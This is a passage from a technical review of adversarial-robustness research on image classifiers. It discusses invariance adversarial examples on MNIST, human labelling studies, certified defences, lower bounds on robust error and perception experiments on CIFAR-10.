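Here t is the target image, and clip limits each difference to between −ε and ε. At a budget of 0.4, a black pixel that should become white reaches 0.4, and a white pixel that should become black drops only to 0.6. The old digit is therefore still brighter than the new strokes, which helps explain why this attack often fails to change what people see.

One of the researchers also edited 50 random test images by hand, making whatever changes seemed most likely to turn each digit into another. The editing program kept every change within the budget.

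### What the labellers saw

Tramèr and colleagues asked 40 people to classify 100 digits each. Half were unaltered MNIST images and half came from the attacks. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled an image agreed on the same new digit. All the labellers agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered images, and more than 90% agreed on the other two.

| Attack | Images whose label changed |
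|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
| L∞ at 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, by hand | 88% |

Each success puts an upper limit on the label-changing distance of one image, so the last row means that about 88% of the hand-edited digits could become another digit at an L∞ size of 0.4 or less. A failure is much weaker evidence, since a better attack might have succeeded. Hand editing succeeded barely more often than the algorithm at 0.3, but more than twice as often at 0.4. This suggests that 0.3 is close to the label-changing distance for many digits and that 0.4 is beyond it for most.

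Some of the success rates reported for the automated attacks may be higher than the 70% rule would give. Tramèr and colleagues report that, out of 100 images, the L0 attack changed the label of 55, people kept the original label for 34, and they reached no agreement on 18, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen and colleagues described the same study in 2019. Their text reports 48 changed labels, which would make the total exactly 100, but their table reports 55%. For the L∞ attack at 0.3, their text reports 14 changed labels and their table reports 21%. The higher figures probably count every image whose most common answer was a new digit, because both papers used that looser rule to choose images for testing the models. Under the 70% rule, the success rates would be 48% and 14%.

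Each image also received few labels. Forty people each judged 50 altered images, for a total of 2,000 answers. If all 300 automated images came from this one round, each received fewer than seven answers on average, so one person's answer could decide whether an image passed the 70% threshold.

### How the models answered

Tramèr and colleagues then tested six classifiers on the images whose labels had changed. The defended ones were leading designs from 2017 and 2018. One used a sparse Fourier transform to resist changes to a few pixels. Two were adversarially trained networks, one with an L∞ budget of 0.3 and the other with an L2 budget of 2.

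The remaining two came from Schott and colleagues. Their Analysis by Synthesis (ABS) model learns a separate generative model for each digit. To classify an image, it searches for the best reconstruction each model can produce and chooses the digit whose model fits the image best. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 at a threshold of 0.5. Schott and colleagues wanted a classifier that would err only on images that people also find ambiguous, and they reported that most successful attacks on ABS pushed images towards such ambiguity.

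In the table below, "robust" is accuracy under an ordinary attack, where the original label counts as correct. "Agrees" is the share of successful invariance examples for which the model gave the label people chose. The L0 robustness test allowed 25 changed pixels.

| Model | L0: robust | L0: agrees | L∞ 0.3: robust | L∞ 0.3: agrees | L∞ 0.4: robust | L∞ 0.4: agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
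| Undefended ResNet-18 | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19%* | 0% | 27%* |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| L∞ training at 0.3 | 0% | 56%* | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16%* |
| L2 training at 2 | 40% | 27%* | 1% | 5%* | 0% | 19%* |

An asterisk marks a change outside the budget or norm that the defence was designed for. A wrong answer on such a change doesn't contradict any claim made for the defence, but it still shows what the model is insensitive to.

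In all three tests, every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended model did. The pattern is clearest at an L∞ size of 0.3, where the two most robust models, with scores of 92% and 77%, never gave the new label. Binary-ABS did almost as badly at 0.4. This fits how rounding works, since the attack leaves new strokes at 0.4 and old ones at 0.6, and rounding therefore mostly restores the original digit.

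Among the defended models, greater robustness did not always go with lower agreement with people. Binary-ABS was the most robust model in L0, but the L2-trained network was less robust and agreed with people much less often. The L∞-trained network had no L0 robustness and still agreed with people less often than the undefended model. The comparisons also rest on few images. The 0.3 column covers only 21, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images and the 14% for ABS is three.

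The claim that every defence does worse than no defence also depends on the ResNet-18 that Tramèr and colleagues used as the undefended model in 2020. In the 2019 version of the experiment, the undefended baseline of Jacobsen and colleagues agreed with people on 54% of the L0 examples, slightly less than ABS at 58%. On the L∞ examples at 0.3, it agreed with them on 0%, no better than any of the defended models.

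In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained the same network design at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and tested each version on the invariance examples. Agreement with the human labellers fell as the training budget rose. It also fell when they trained networks at L1 budgets from 0 to 15 and tested them on the L0 examples, even though accuracy under an ordinary L0 attack of 25 pixels rose from 41% at a training budget of 5 to 65% at 15. These results are better evidence than the six-model table that robust training itself increases invariance, because only the training budget varied, whereas the table compared unlike models.

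### Breaking a certified classifier

Attack scores only estimate robustness, so the models above might have been less robust than they seemed. To rule this out for a model, one needs a certificate, which is a proof of its robustness. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained MNIST classifiers whose answers they could prove to be constant within an L∞ ball.

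Their method, CROWN-IBP, builds on interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel's value with the range of values an attacker could give it. Suppose two pixels have values 0.2 and 0.9, and the budget is 0.4. Since brightness must stay between 0 and 1, the first can range from 0 to 0.6 and the second from 0.5 to 1. A unit in the network that computes twice the first pixel minus the second can then output anything from −1 to 0.7. Repeating this calculation layer by layer gives a range for the final scores. If the correct class scores higher than every other class throughout that range, no change within the budget can alter the answer.

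These ranges are often much wider than necessary, which makes training unstable. Zhang and colleagues combined them with a tighter bound based on linear approximations and trained the network to keep the guaranteed lead of the correct class as large as possible. At a budget of 0.4, they could not certify the correct answer for 12.06% of test images, compared with 15.01% for the previous best method. For the other 87.9%, the classifier provably gives the original label to every image in the ball.

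Tramèr and colleagues ran this classifier on all 100 images from their automated attack at 0.4, including those that people still gave the original label. It gave the original MNIST label for 96% of them, which is an excellent result by the usual measure and consistent with the certificate. Its accuracy against the labels that people gave the altered images was only 63% according to the results section, or 60% according to the introduction. The higher figure fits the labelling data, because people changed the label of 37 images, and a classifier that always repeated the original label would be right on the other 63.

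People assigned a new digit to 88% of the 50 images edited by hand. The classifier agreed with people on only 12% of the 50, where random guessing among ten digits would give about 10%. It had evidently kept giving the original labels, as its certificate requires for most images.

The proof was correct, but at this budget most of the hand-edited images had become other digits, so a stronger certificate would only have guaranteed more wrong answers.

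### What carries over beyond the training budget

Tramèr and colleagues adversarially trained a network at 0.3. It was 92% accurate under an ordinary attack at 0.3 but only 7% accurate at 0.4. Mądry and colleagues had seen a similarly sharp drop just past the training budget. Although the network was no longer robust at 0.4, it gave the new label to only 16% of the successful invariance examples at that budget, in which the changes turned one digit into another. The undefended network gave the new label to 51%. As with the network trained at 0.2, excessive invariance extended further past the training budget than robustness did.

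The two results are compatible because an ordinary attack searches the whole ball for one change that makes this particular network misclassify the image, whereas the invariance attack makes a change designed to alter what people see, without using any knowledge of the network. A network can misclassify an image somewhere in nearly every ball of radius 0.4 and still give the same answer almost everywhere else, including on images that people read as a different digit.

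Thresholding may explain why the drop is so sharp. A filter that suppresses values below about 0.3 cancels many changes of that size but lets part of a larger change through. An attacker can arrange the part that gets through into the pattern that most confuses the network. A stroke that makes sense to a person may not form such a pattern.

For a while, 0.3 also looked like the upper limit for training. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes attempts to retrain the MNIST network at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0, none of which succeeded above 0.3. According to the paper, this is understandable because such large changes are clearly visible. Tramèr and colleagues later trained a network that was 90% accurate under attack at 0.4 by using a weaker attacker for the first pass through the data. The earlier failures therefore came from the training procedure.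 Most digits can change class at a budget of 0.4, but the network could still score well on the test data because MNIST contains few of the images that would expose the problem.

A larger budget could also change which model looked best. According to Schott and colleagues, a comparison at 0.3 favours the network of Mądry and colleagues, but one at 0.35 would have favoured Binary-ABS. The labelling study gives reason to doubt that a win at 0.35 makes Binary-ABS the better classifier, because some digits have already changed class at 0.3 and many more have at 0.4.

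### How far the results reach

The human study shows beyond reasonable doubt that some digits change class within budgets that researchers had used to measure robustness. A few clear examples are enough to support this conclusion, and the labellers didn't know which changes the attacker had intended. Editing images by hand doesn't weaken the conclusion, because a person who turns a 3 into a convincing 5 within the budget has shown that the budget allows a change of class.

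The percentages are less certain because they come from 100 test images for each automated attack and 50 for hand editing. One of the researchers did the hand editing, and another editor might have done better or worse than 88%.

It is unclear whether the same problem arises outside MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had achieved strong robustness at large budgets. The attack also depends on MNIST images being centred digits on a black background, because the nearest training image in pixel space then often has a similar shape. For photographs, the nearest image may just have a similar background.

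*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) studied a related failure on several datasets. Its attack sets a minimum size for the change instead of a maximum, and alters the image by at least that much while keeping the model's original, correct answer. On CIFAR-10, the photographs became coloured noise. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered images but only 8% of those altered by an L2 size of about 16, for which they chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The model remained 100% accurate by the original labels.

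Most of these images no longer belonged to any class, so they are not invariance adversarial examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them. Digits were harder to make unrecognisable. On MNIST, a second network that the attack had not targeted still recognised 94% of the altered images at the largest size. Borji also found that adversarial training gave no protection on CIFAR-10. But the attack already succeeded every time against the undefended network, so the experiment could not have shown that adversarial training makes the problem worse.

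### Training on invariance examples

Rauter and colleagues, who had confirmed that adversarial training lowers accuracy on the hand-made examples, tried adding altered digits to the training set in 2023. They used the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues to make 500 new images, asked ten people to label them, and took the most common answer for each image as its true label. Judged against these answers, the algorithm's own labels were often unreliable. When an ordinary network continued its training with the algorithm's labels, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell from 99.9% to 7.9%.

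Human labels gave better results, especially when Rauter and colleagues mixed the new images into adversarial training from the start:

| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attack at 0.3 | Invariance examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with algorithm's labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Adversarial, then invariance examples with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
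| Both together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on both kinds of example together recovered more than half of the accuracy that adversarial training had lost on invariance examples, but reduced ordinary robustness by about ten points. Rauter and colleagues calculated that combined training works best when between 43% and 90% of the attacks are invariance examples. Adversarial training alone is better below that range, and ordinary training is better above it. No method beat the ordinary network's 80.0% on the invariance examples.

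These numbers are preliminary. Training was unstable, and stopping it at a favourable moment would have given 87% and 76% instead of 79.0% and 71.0%. Rauter and colleagues used one small network, 500 new training images, and 100 test images for each kind of attack. They reused the attack and the hand-made images of Tramèr and colleagues, so their study confirms the effect on another network but does not independently check the images.

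Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, tried to learn a better distance during training. Their loss pulls an image and its altered version together in the network's internal representation and pushes images of other classes away. Applying this loss to ordinary adversarial examples lowered accuracy on invariance examples from 85.67% to 82.49%. Applying it to invariance examples as well raised it to 87.80%.

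This small gain is hard to interpret. The loss treats an invariance example as a match for the original image, so if the digit has changed, training encourages the invariance it should remove. Ovalle and colleagues also didn't report asking people to label the altered images, and Tramèr and colleagues had found that most of their own automated L∞ attacks failed to change the digit. Without human labels, a higher score could mean either that the network recognises the new digits or that it ignores the changes more consistently. Ovalle and colleagues tested only one ordinary attack, the fast gradient sign method, and Mądry and colleagues had already shown that networks trained against that attack at large budgets can fail completely against projected gradient descent.

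Robust models may be an easier source of label-changing images. Addepalli and colleagues analysed a simple two-class problem with one feature that usually matches the true label and many others that are only weakly related to it. Attacks on an ordinary classifier mostly alter the weak features and leave the true label intact, while attacks on a robust classifier alter the strong feature and so tend to change the true label. They used this difference to train colour-image classifiers at larger perturbation budgets, treating changes that preserve the label differently from those that may not.

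## What datasets leave out: class distances and overly robust features

The certified digit classifier that kept its original answer on nearly every hand-edited image also correctly classifies at least 87.9% of the ordinary MNIST test images. A classifier can ignore changes large enough to turn one digit into another and still tell most test digits apart, because a test set contains only a small selection of the images that people can label. Ignoring a change does not reduce test accuracy if no two test images differ in that way.

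Tramèr and colleagues ask whether a classifier with too large a perturbation budget can fit its training data, and whether it can then do well on new data. Fitting the training data depends on the distances between images of different classes, while doing well on new data depends on what the images of each class have in common.

### When two balls overlap

If two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other in any given p-norm, their balls of radius ε overlap, and no classifier can be robust at both. For example, no classifier can be robust at a budget of 0.3 on both a 3 and a 7 that are 0.5 apart in L∞.

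Tramèr and colleagues state a weaker condition, that no two training images with different labels lie within ε of each other. This is necessary for a robust classifier but not sufficient. The 3 and the 7 above satisfy it at a budget of 0.3 because neither lies inside the other's ball, even though the balls overlap.

If all images of different classes are more than 2ε apart, a perfectly robust classifier exists. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proved this with a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member. An image of a 3, for example, is more than 2ε from every other class. If an attacker moves it by at most ε, it is still within ε of the 3s and more than ε from every other class, so the classifier still answers "3".

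### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues measured these distances in four datasets. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet photographs into nine classes. The table gives the smallest L∞ distance between two training images of different classes, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class. The last column is half the smaller distance, which is the largest budget at which balls around training images of different classes do not overlap.

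| Dataset | Budget in the study | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest budget without overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 (27/255) |
| SVHN | 0.031 (8/255) | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 (12/255) |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 (23/255) |

The SVHN and Restricted ImageNet figures leave out a few images that appear twice with different labels. One SVHN photograph is labelled both 1 and 5, and three Restricted ImageNet photographs are labelled both cat and dog. No classifier can label both copies correctly, even with a perturbation budget of zero.

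The usual budgets are well below these limits. Even the MNIST budget of 0.3, three times the one in the table, causes no overlap. At 0.4, only a very few balls around training images overlap, because the average training digit is 0.990 from its nearest neighbour in another class. No test digit conflicts with a training digit of another class at that budget. A classifier could therefore be trained at 0.4 with almost no conflict in the data, even though people can turn most digits into other digits within that distance.

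To check that a neural network can represent such a classifier, Yang and colleagues trained networks with access to the test images. Under attack, these networks scored 99.98% on MNIST at a perturbation size of 0.1, and 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10 at 0.031. Without the test images, none of their training methods exceeded 52.3% under attack on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training reached about 93% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images but only 43.5% on the test images. They concluded that the usual loss of accuracy in robust training comes from current methods rather than the task itself.

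That conclusion concerns accuracy on the images in a dataset, so it is compatible with the trade-off between sensitivity and invariance, which concerns every image that people can label. At a budget of 0.3, a classifier could have perfect robust accuracy on MNIST and still misclassify every digit that someone had changed into another digit within that budget.

Yang and colleagues repeated their measurements after giving every image a random label. The smallest distance between training images with different labels fell from 0.737 to 0.231 on MNIST and from 0.212 to 0.125 on CIFAR-10, and they inferred that real classes are better separated than arbitrary groups of images. But the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour with a different label fell only from 0.479 to 0.476. The random labels also satisfied the 2ε condition at the budgets in the table, since 0.231 is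 more than twice 0.1 and 0.125 is more than twice 0.031. A classifier could therefore fit these meaningless labels and still be perfectly robust on the training images at those budgets. Most of the separation on CIFAR-10 seems to come from how far apart any two photographs are in L∞, whatever they show.

Separation doesn't guarantee that a classifier will do well on new images either. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) accepts the measurements but points out that an image can be far from every other class and even farther from the other images in its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gets such an image wrong. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) compared altered versions of MNIST with the same distance between classes. In one comparison, robust accuracy was 91.3% on a smoothed version and 94.6% and 98.6% on the other two.

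### The fewest errors any classifier can make

When some balls overlap, a classifier must make errors, and the minimum number depends on which balls overlap. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, showed how to compute this minimum for two classes. They used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10.

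The method first marks a conflict between every 3 and 7 within 2ε of each other. It then pairs as many conflicting 3s and 7s as possible, using each image at most once. An attacker can move both images of a pair to the same halfway point, so a classifier must fail on at least one of them. Using each image only once prevents double counting. If one 3 conflicts with two 7s, a classifier can misclassify the 3 and get both 7s right, so the two conflicts force only one error.

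Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another as cheaply as possible. Here, moving a 3 onto a 7 costs 0 if they conflict and 1 if they don't. If C is the lowest average cost, then

minimum robust error = (1 − C)/2

If 200 of the 2,000 images of 3s can each be paired with a conflicting 7, C is 0.9 and the minimum error is 5%, or 200 of the 4,000 images. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this minimum, so no one can improve the bound without more data.

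Under the L∞ norm, the minimum error on MNIST was almost always zero until the budget reached 0.5. At that point every pair of images conflicts, because an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. On CIFAR-10, the minimum error rose above zero only after 0.2, or 51/255. The defences of the time had worked only up to 0.1.

In L2, Bhagoji and colleagues' adversarial training stopped converging at budgets above 3.8 on MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suggested that too many attacked images were then close to the boundary between the classes. Later results make a lack of room between the classes an unlikely explanation for the failure on CIFAR-10.

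Those results come from Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, who extended the method to more than two classes. With more classes, three or more balls can share a point, and a classifier may do best by answering at random. Let pᵥ be the weight of image v in the dataset, and let qᵥ be the probability that the classifier is right at the worst point in v's ball. The highest possible robust accuracy is the solution of a linear programme, an optimisation problem that standard software can solve:

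maximise Σ pᵥqᵥ, with every qᵥ ≥ 0 and Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over each set of conflicting images

A set of images conflicts if the images all belong to different classes and their balls share a point. For three equally common images, one from each of three classes, the minimum error depends on how the balls overlap. If each pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, the classifier can choose at random between the two possible classes in each overlap and be right half the time for every image, so the minimum error is 50%. If one point lies in all three balls, the classifier's probabilities for the three classes at that point can add up to no more than 1, and the minimum error rises to 67%.

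In practice, sets of three or four images hardly changed the answer at small budgets, so Dai and colleagues could get close to the true minimum from pairs alone. They compared it with the best certified classifiers on a public leaderboard:

| Dataset | L2 budget | Error of best certified classifier | Minimum possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
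| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

The second zero must be rounded, because Dai and colleagues found a minimum of 0.45% at a budget of 2.0 for the digits 1, 4 and 7 alone. But rounding is far too small to explain the gap between the two columns. The average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to its nearest neighbour in another class ranges from 8.2 to 10.9, depending on the class, while the benchmark budget is 0.5.

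A further experiment suggests that conflicts between images did not limit training. Using three CIFAR-10 classes and a budget of 3, Dai and colleagues removed the training images that even the best classifier could not get fully right. Robust error on all the training images was 57% before the removal and 64% after it, compared with 67% for guessing.

### Limits from uncertain labels

Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, arrived at a much lower ceiling. The Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can achieve when an input does not fully determine its label. For example, a photograph of an animal from behind may look like a cat but show a dog. If p(k | x) is the probability that input x belongs to class k, then

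Bayes error = E [ 1 − max over k of p(k | x) ]

In robust training, a classifier learns to give all of an input's neighbours the same label as the input. Zhang and Sun model this by spreading each label evenly over the surrounding ball, an operation called convolution. This can make classes overlap where they didn't before, and Zhang and Sun proved that it never lowers the Bayes error.

Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the label is the sign, so the Bayes error is zero. A perturbation budget of 0.1 spreads the labels across the boundary, and the new distribution has a Bayes error of 2.5%. The effect on robust accuracy is larger, because a single wrong answer within 0.1 of an input counts as a failure. The 10% of inputs between −0.1 and 0.1 all have neighbours of the other class within that distance, so no classifier can be correct at every point around them.

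Applying this to photographs requires knowing how likely every possible image is in each class. Zhang and Sun estimated these probabilities with kernel density estimation, which places a small, smooth hill of probability around each known image and adds up the hills. For CIFAR-10, they calculated that certified robust accuracy could not exceed 67.49%. The best published result had risen from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023, which by their account left little room for improvement.

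This ceiling is hard to reconcile with minimum errors of zero unless the two methods describe different things. Yang, Bhagoji, Dai and their colleagues calculated what is possible on one set of images, each with a fixed label. Zhang and Sun estimated what is possible for a whole population of images, including ones that nobody has photographed. Their estimate can account for missing images, but it depends on the shape and width of the hills. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 training images provide little information about what lies between them, and wide hills would make classes overlap whether or not any real images do. The 67.49% figure is therefore much less certain than its two decimal places suggest.

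Zhang and Sun also distinguish consistent predictions from correct ones. Their stricter definition of robustness requires a classifier to give every neighbour its own true label. If the true label changes inside the ball, no classifier can be robust there. They note that the neighbours' true labels are often unknown, so researchers usually check only whether the neighbours get the original label. The score from this usual check can therefore exceed the limit under the stricter definition, and they derive a separate limit for it.

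*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker requirement that allows a classifier to be wrong on a small part of each perturbation ball. Uncertain labels still impose a minimum error, which is at least as large as the minimum for full robustness within a much smaller ball.

### Images that nobody collected

Limits based on distances between images are too generous as a guide to safe budgets, because they are based only on conflicts between images in the dataset. The distance from a digit x to the nearest digit of another class is an upper limit on the label-changing distance ε*(x). On MNIST this limit averages 0.990, but hand editing changed the class of 88% of digits at a distance of 0.4 or less.

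The difference is so large because L∞ distance measures only the largest change to any pixel. If one person writes a 3 and another writes a 5, some pixel will almost certainly be white in one image and black in the other. That pixel alone makes the distance about 1, however similar the rest are. An editor who starts from the 3 can fade some strokes and add others without changing any pixel by more than 0.4.

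Adding the edited digits to the dataset would sharply lower the limit. A digit and its edited version are at most 0.4 apart, so if they belong to different classes, they conflict at any budget of 0.2 or more. The 50 digits chosen for hand editing and the 44 edited versions that became other digits form a set of 94 images with 44 conflicting pairs. At a budget of 0.2, any classifier must fail on at least 44 of the images, a robust error of 47%, compared with a minimum of zero for the original MNIST digits.

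Even collecting more ordinary images raises the minimum error. Dai and colleagues computed it for the digits 1, 4 and 7 with 1,000 training images of each digit and again with all the training images:

| L2 budget | 1,000 images per digit | All training images |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.2% | 0.45% |
| 2.5 | 1.9% | 2.6% |
| 3.0 | 8.8% | 11.0% |
| 3.5 | 22.8% | 25.9% |

The CIFAR-10 results differ in the same direction. Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 cat images and 2,000 horse images and found no conflicts in L∞ until the budget passed 0.2. Yang and colleagues used 50,000 images in ten classes, and the closest pair they found would conflict at a budget of 0.106.

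But collecting more MNIST digits might never reveal the whole problem. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white, while the images altered by Tramèr and colleagues have grey strokes and traces of the old digit. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST dataset might not contain such images. People can read them, but the process that produced MNIST would not generate them.

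### Features that are too robust

Because the training data contains no conflicts, an excessively invariant classifier can fit it, but a classifier could also do so by memorising every image. To do well on new images, it must use features that those images share with the training data. If it is also robust at a budget that can change the true label, those features must remain even when an image is changed enough to belong to another class. Tramèr and colleagues call these overly robust features. The certified classifier's success on unseen test digits is evidence that MNIST contains them.

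Tramèr and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of how a dataset can come to contain such features. Each input has d + 2 features, all of which depend on a hidden value z that is equally likely to be 1 or −1:

- x₁ = z/2
- x₂ = z with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −z otherwise
- x₃, …, x_(d+2) each come from a normal distribution with mean z/√d and variance k

The oracle's label is the sign of x₁. Since x₁ is always 0.5 or −0.5, an attacker who can alter each feature by slightly more than 0.5 can change the true label.

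The number k controls how closely the other features follow the label. In the real world, k is high. If k is 100, for example, x₂ has the same sign as the label only 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets tend to leave out unusual inputs, so the remaining ones are more alike. Tramèr and colleagues model this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small.

With α = 0.1, x₂ matches the label with probability (1 + 1/1.1)/2, or about 95.5%, so a classifier that uses only the sign of x₂ has that accuracy on the cleaned data. Because x₂ is always 1 or −1, no change of up to 0.99 can reverse its sign, so the classifier's robust accuracy at 0.99 is the same.

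An attacker can take a positive input with x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 1 and lower x₁ by 0.99, to −0.49. The true label becomes negative, but x₂ is still 1 and the classifier still outputs "positive". The attacker can do this to every input that the classifier labels correctly, so in the worst case the classifier's label never matches the oracle's.

The usual score gives the opposite ranking. The table compares this classifier with one that uses the sign of x₁ and so matches the oracle on every possible input:

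| | Uses x₁ | Uses x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on cleaned data | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.4 | 100% | 95.5% |
| Robust accuracy at 0.99 | 0% | 95.5% |
| Worst-case agreement with the oracle at 0.99 | 100% | 0% |

At a perturbation budget of 0.4 the better classifier scores higher, but at 0.99 its correct response to a change in x₁ always counts as a failure. Adversarial training at 0.99 would therefore favour x₂.

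These figures assume that every label in the dataset is correct. Tramèr and colleagues allow for a small probability δ that a label is wrong, but leave it out when they state that the second classifier's robust accuracy is at least 1 − α/2, or 95%. This slip doesn't affect the argument, but the figure falls to 94.5% if 1% of labels are wrong.

The model is also meant to explain excessive sensitivity. Each feature from x₃ onwards is a very weak clue, but a classifier that adds up all d of them would be right about 83% of the time on the cleaned data, compared with 54% when k is 100. An attacker can cancel these clues by shifting each feature by only 1/√d, which is 0.01 when d is 10,000. Tramèr and colleagues state that the most accurate classifier on the cleaned data is vulnerable to such small changes.

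Their proof of that statement has a gap. It assumes that the most accurate classifier gives some weight to the weak clues, but x₁ already determines the true label and the labelling errors are random, so a classifier that uses x₁ alone is as accurate as any. That classifier also withstands every change smaller than 0.5. The explanation works better if x₁ is hard to learn, an alternative that Tramèr and colleagues mention in a footnote. The result about x₂ doesn't depend on this step.

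Tramèr and colleagues' example of an overly robust feature in real data is the number of pixels brighter than 0.5. In general, this number should be a poor predictor of whether a digit is an 8, since an 8 written with a thin pen can use less ink than a thick 1. MNIST digits are more uniform, and they report that the count predicts an 8 fairly well in that dataset.

The count is also unaffected by L∞ changes of 0.4. As with rounding, this is because no pixel in a purely black-and-white image can cross 0.5. An attacker can fade the left side of an 8 until people see a 3 without changing the count. A real network probably combines many such clues, and Tramèr and colleagues did not identify which ones their classifiers used.

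### Rotating and shifting the digits

If a classifier relies on a feature that should not matter, its trainers can randomize that feature during training. In the mathematical model, giving x₂ a random sign makes it useless and leaves x₁ as the only reliable feature. At a budget of 0.99, an attacker can reverse x₁, so no classifier can do better than guessing. Randomizing x₂ therefore shows that the budget is too large, a problem hidden by the 95% robust accuracy on the cleaned data.

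Tramèr and colleagues tried this on MNIST using data augmentation, which adds copies of the training images altered in ways that should not change their labels. They trained networks at L∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 against an attacker who first rotated and shifted each digit slightly and then changed its pixels within the budget. For each training image, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 steps of projected gradient descent on each, and kept the most damaging result. In testing, they tried every allowed combination of rotation and shift and ran 100 steps on each.

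Tramèr and colleagues' method of making invariance examples also moves digits to find a close match with another class. An attacker who can move a digit and then change its pixels can therefore produce more images that people would read as a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues expected high robust accuracy to become harder to achieve at large budgets, because a model would have to misclassify such images to achieve it.

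Robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the budget grew. At budgets of 0.25 and above, training converged only if it started at 0.2 and raised the budget in steps of 0.05. On the human-labelled invariance examples at 0.4, networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with people more often than networks trained without them. Even with rotations and shifts, networks trained at large budgets agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

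The remedy may have fallen short partly because rotating or shifting an 8 hardly changes its number of bright pixels, so a network can keep using that number as a clue. Varying stroke thickness would weaken that clue, but trainers would have to know about each misleading feature before they could vary it. The training labels are another obstacle, because adversarial training keeps the original label even when an attack within the budget turns an 8 into a 3.

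## Human perception experiments on natural images

Whether adversarial training also teaches models wrong answers on photographs depends on how much a photograph must change before people see something different in it. Tramèr and colleagues studied this for digits by editing them by hand, but for photographs researchers have mostly used neural networks to compute the changes and then asked people what they saw.

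### Equal sizes, different effects

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested whether a small norm guarantees that an altered image still looks like the original. They asked 399 people to each sort 25 images into ten classes. Some people saw unaltered images, some saw attacks meant to fool only a network, and the rest saw changes of about the same size meant to fool people too. The table gives the share of answers that matched the original label.

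| Images | Size of change | Unaltered | Meant to fool only the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0: 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞: 0.1, about 25/255 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

One of the researchers edited the digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm made both kinds of attack against the robust network of Mądry and colleagues. It steered one kind towards high structural similarity to the original photograph and the other towards low similarity. Structural similarity is a standard measure that compares local patterns of brightness and contrast. Both altered versions of a photograph could lie exactly 6 away from it in L2, yet people gave the original label 89% of the time for the high-similarity kind and 57% for the low-similarity kind.

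A large norm does not guarantee a visible difference either. Sharif and colleagues point to slightly rotated and shifted CIFAR-10 photographs that are still easy to recognise, even though their L2 distance from the originals is at least 15.8 out of a possible 55.4.

People also rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and these ratings suggest that the changes to digits and photographs misled people in different ways. Average confidence for the hand-edited digits was 4.19, nearly as high as for unaltered ones, so most had probably become other digits. For the photographs meant to fool people, confidence fell from more than 4.3 to about 3, and people had to choose one of the ten classes even if they saw only a smear. Tramèr and colleagues cite the L∞ result as evidence that noise of 25/255 reliably fools human labellers. The result shows that such changes can hide the original object, but it is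 weaker evidence that people saw a new one.

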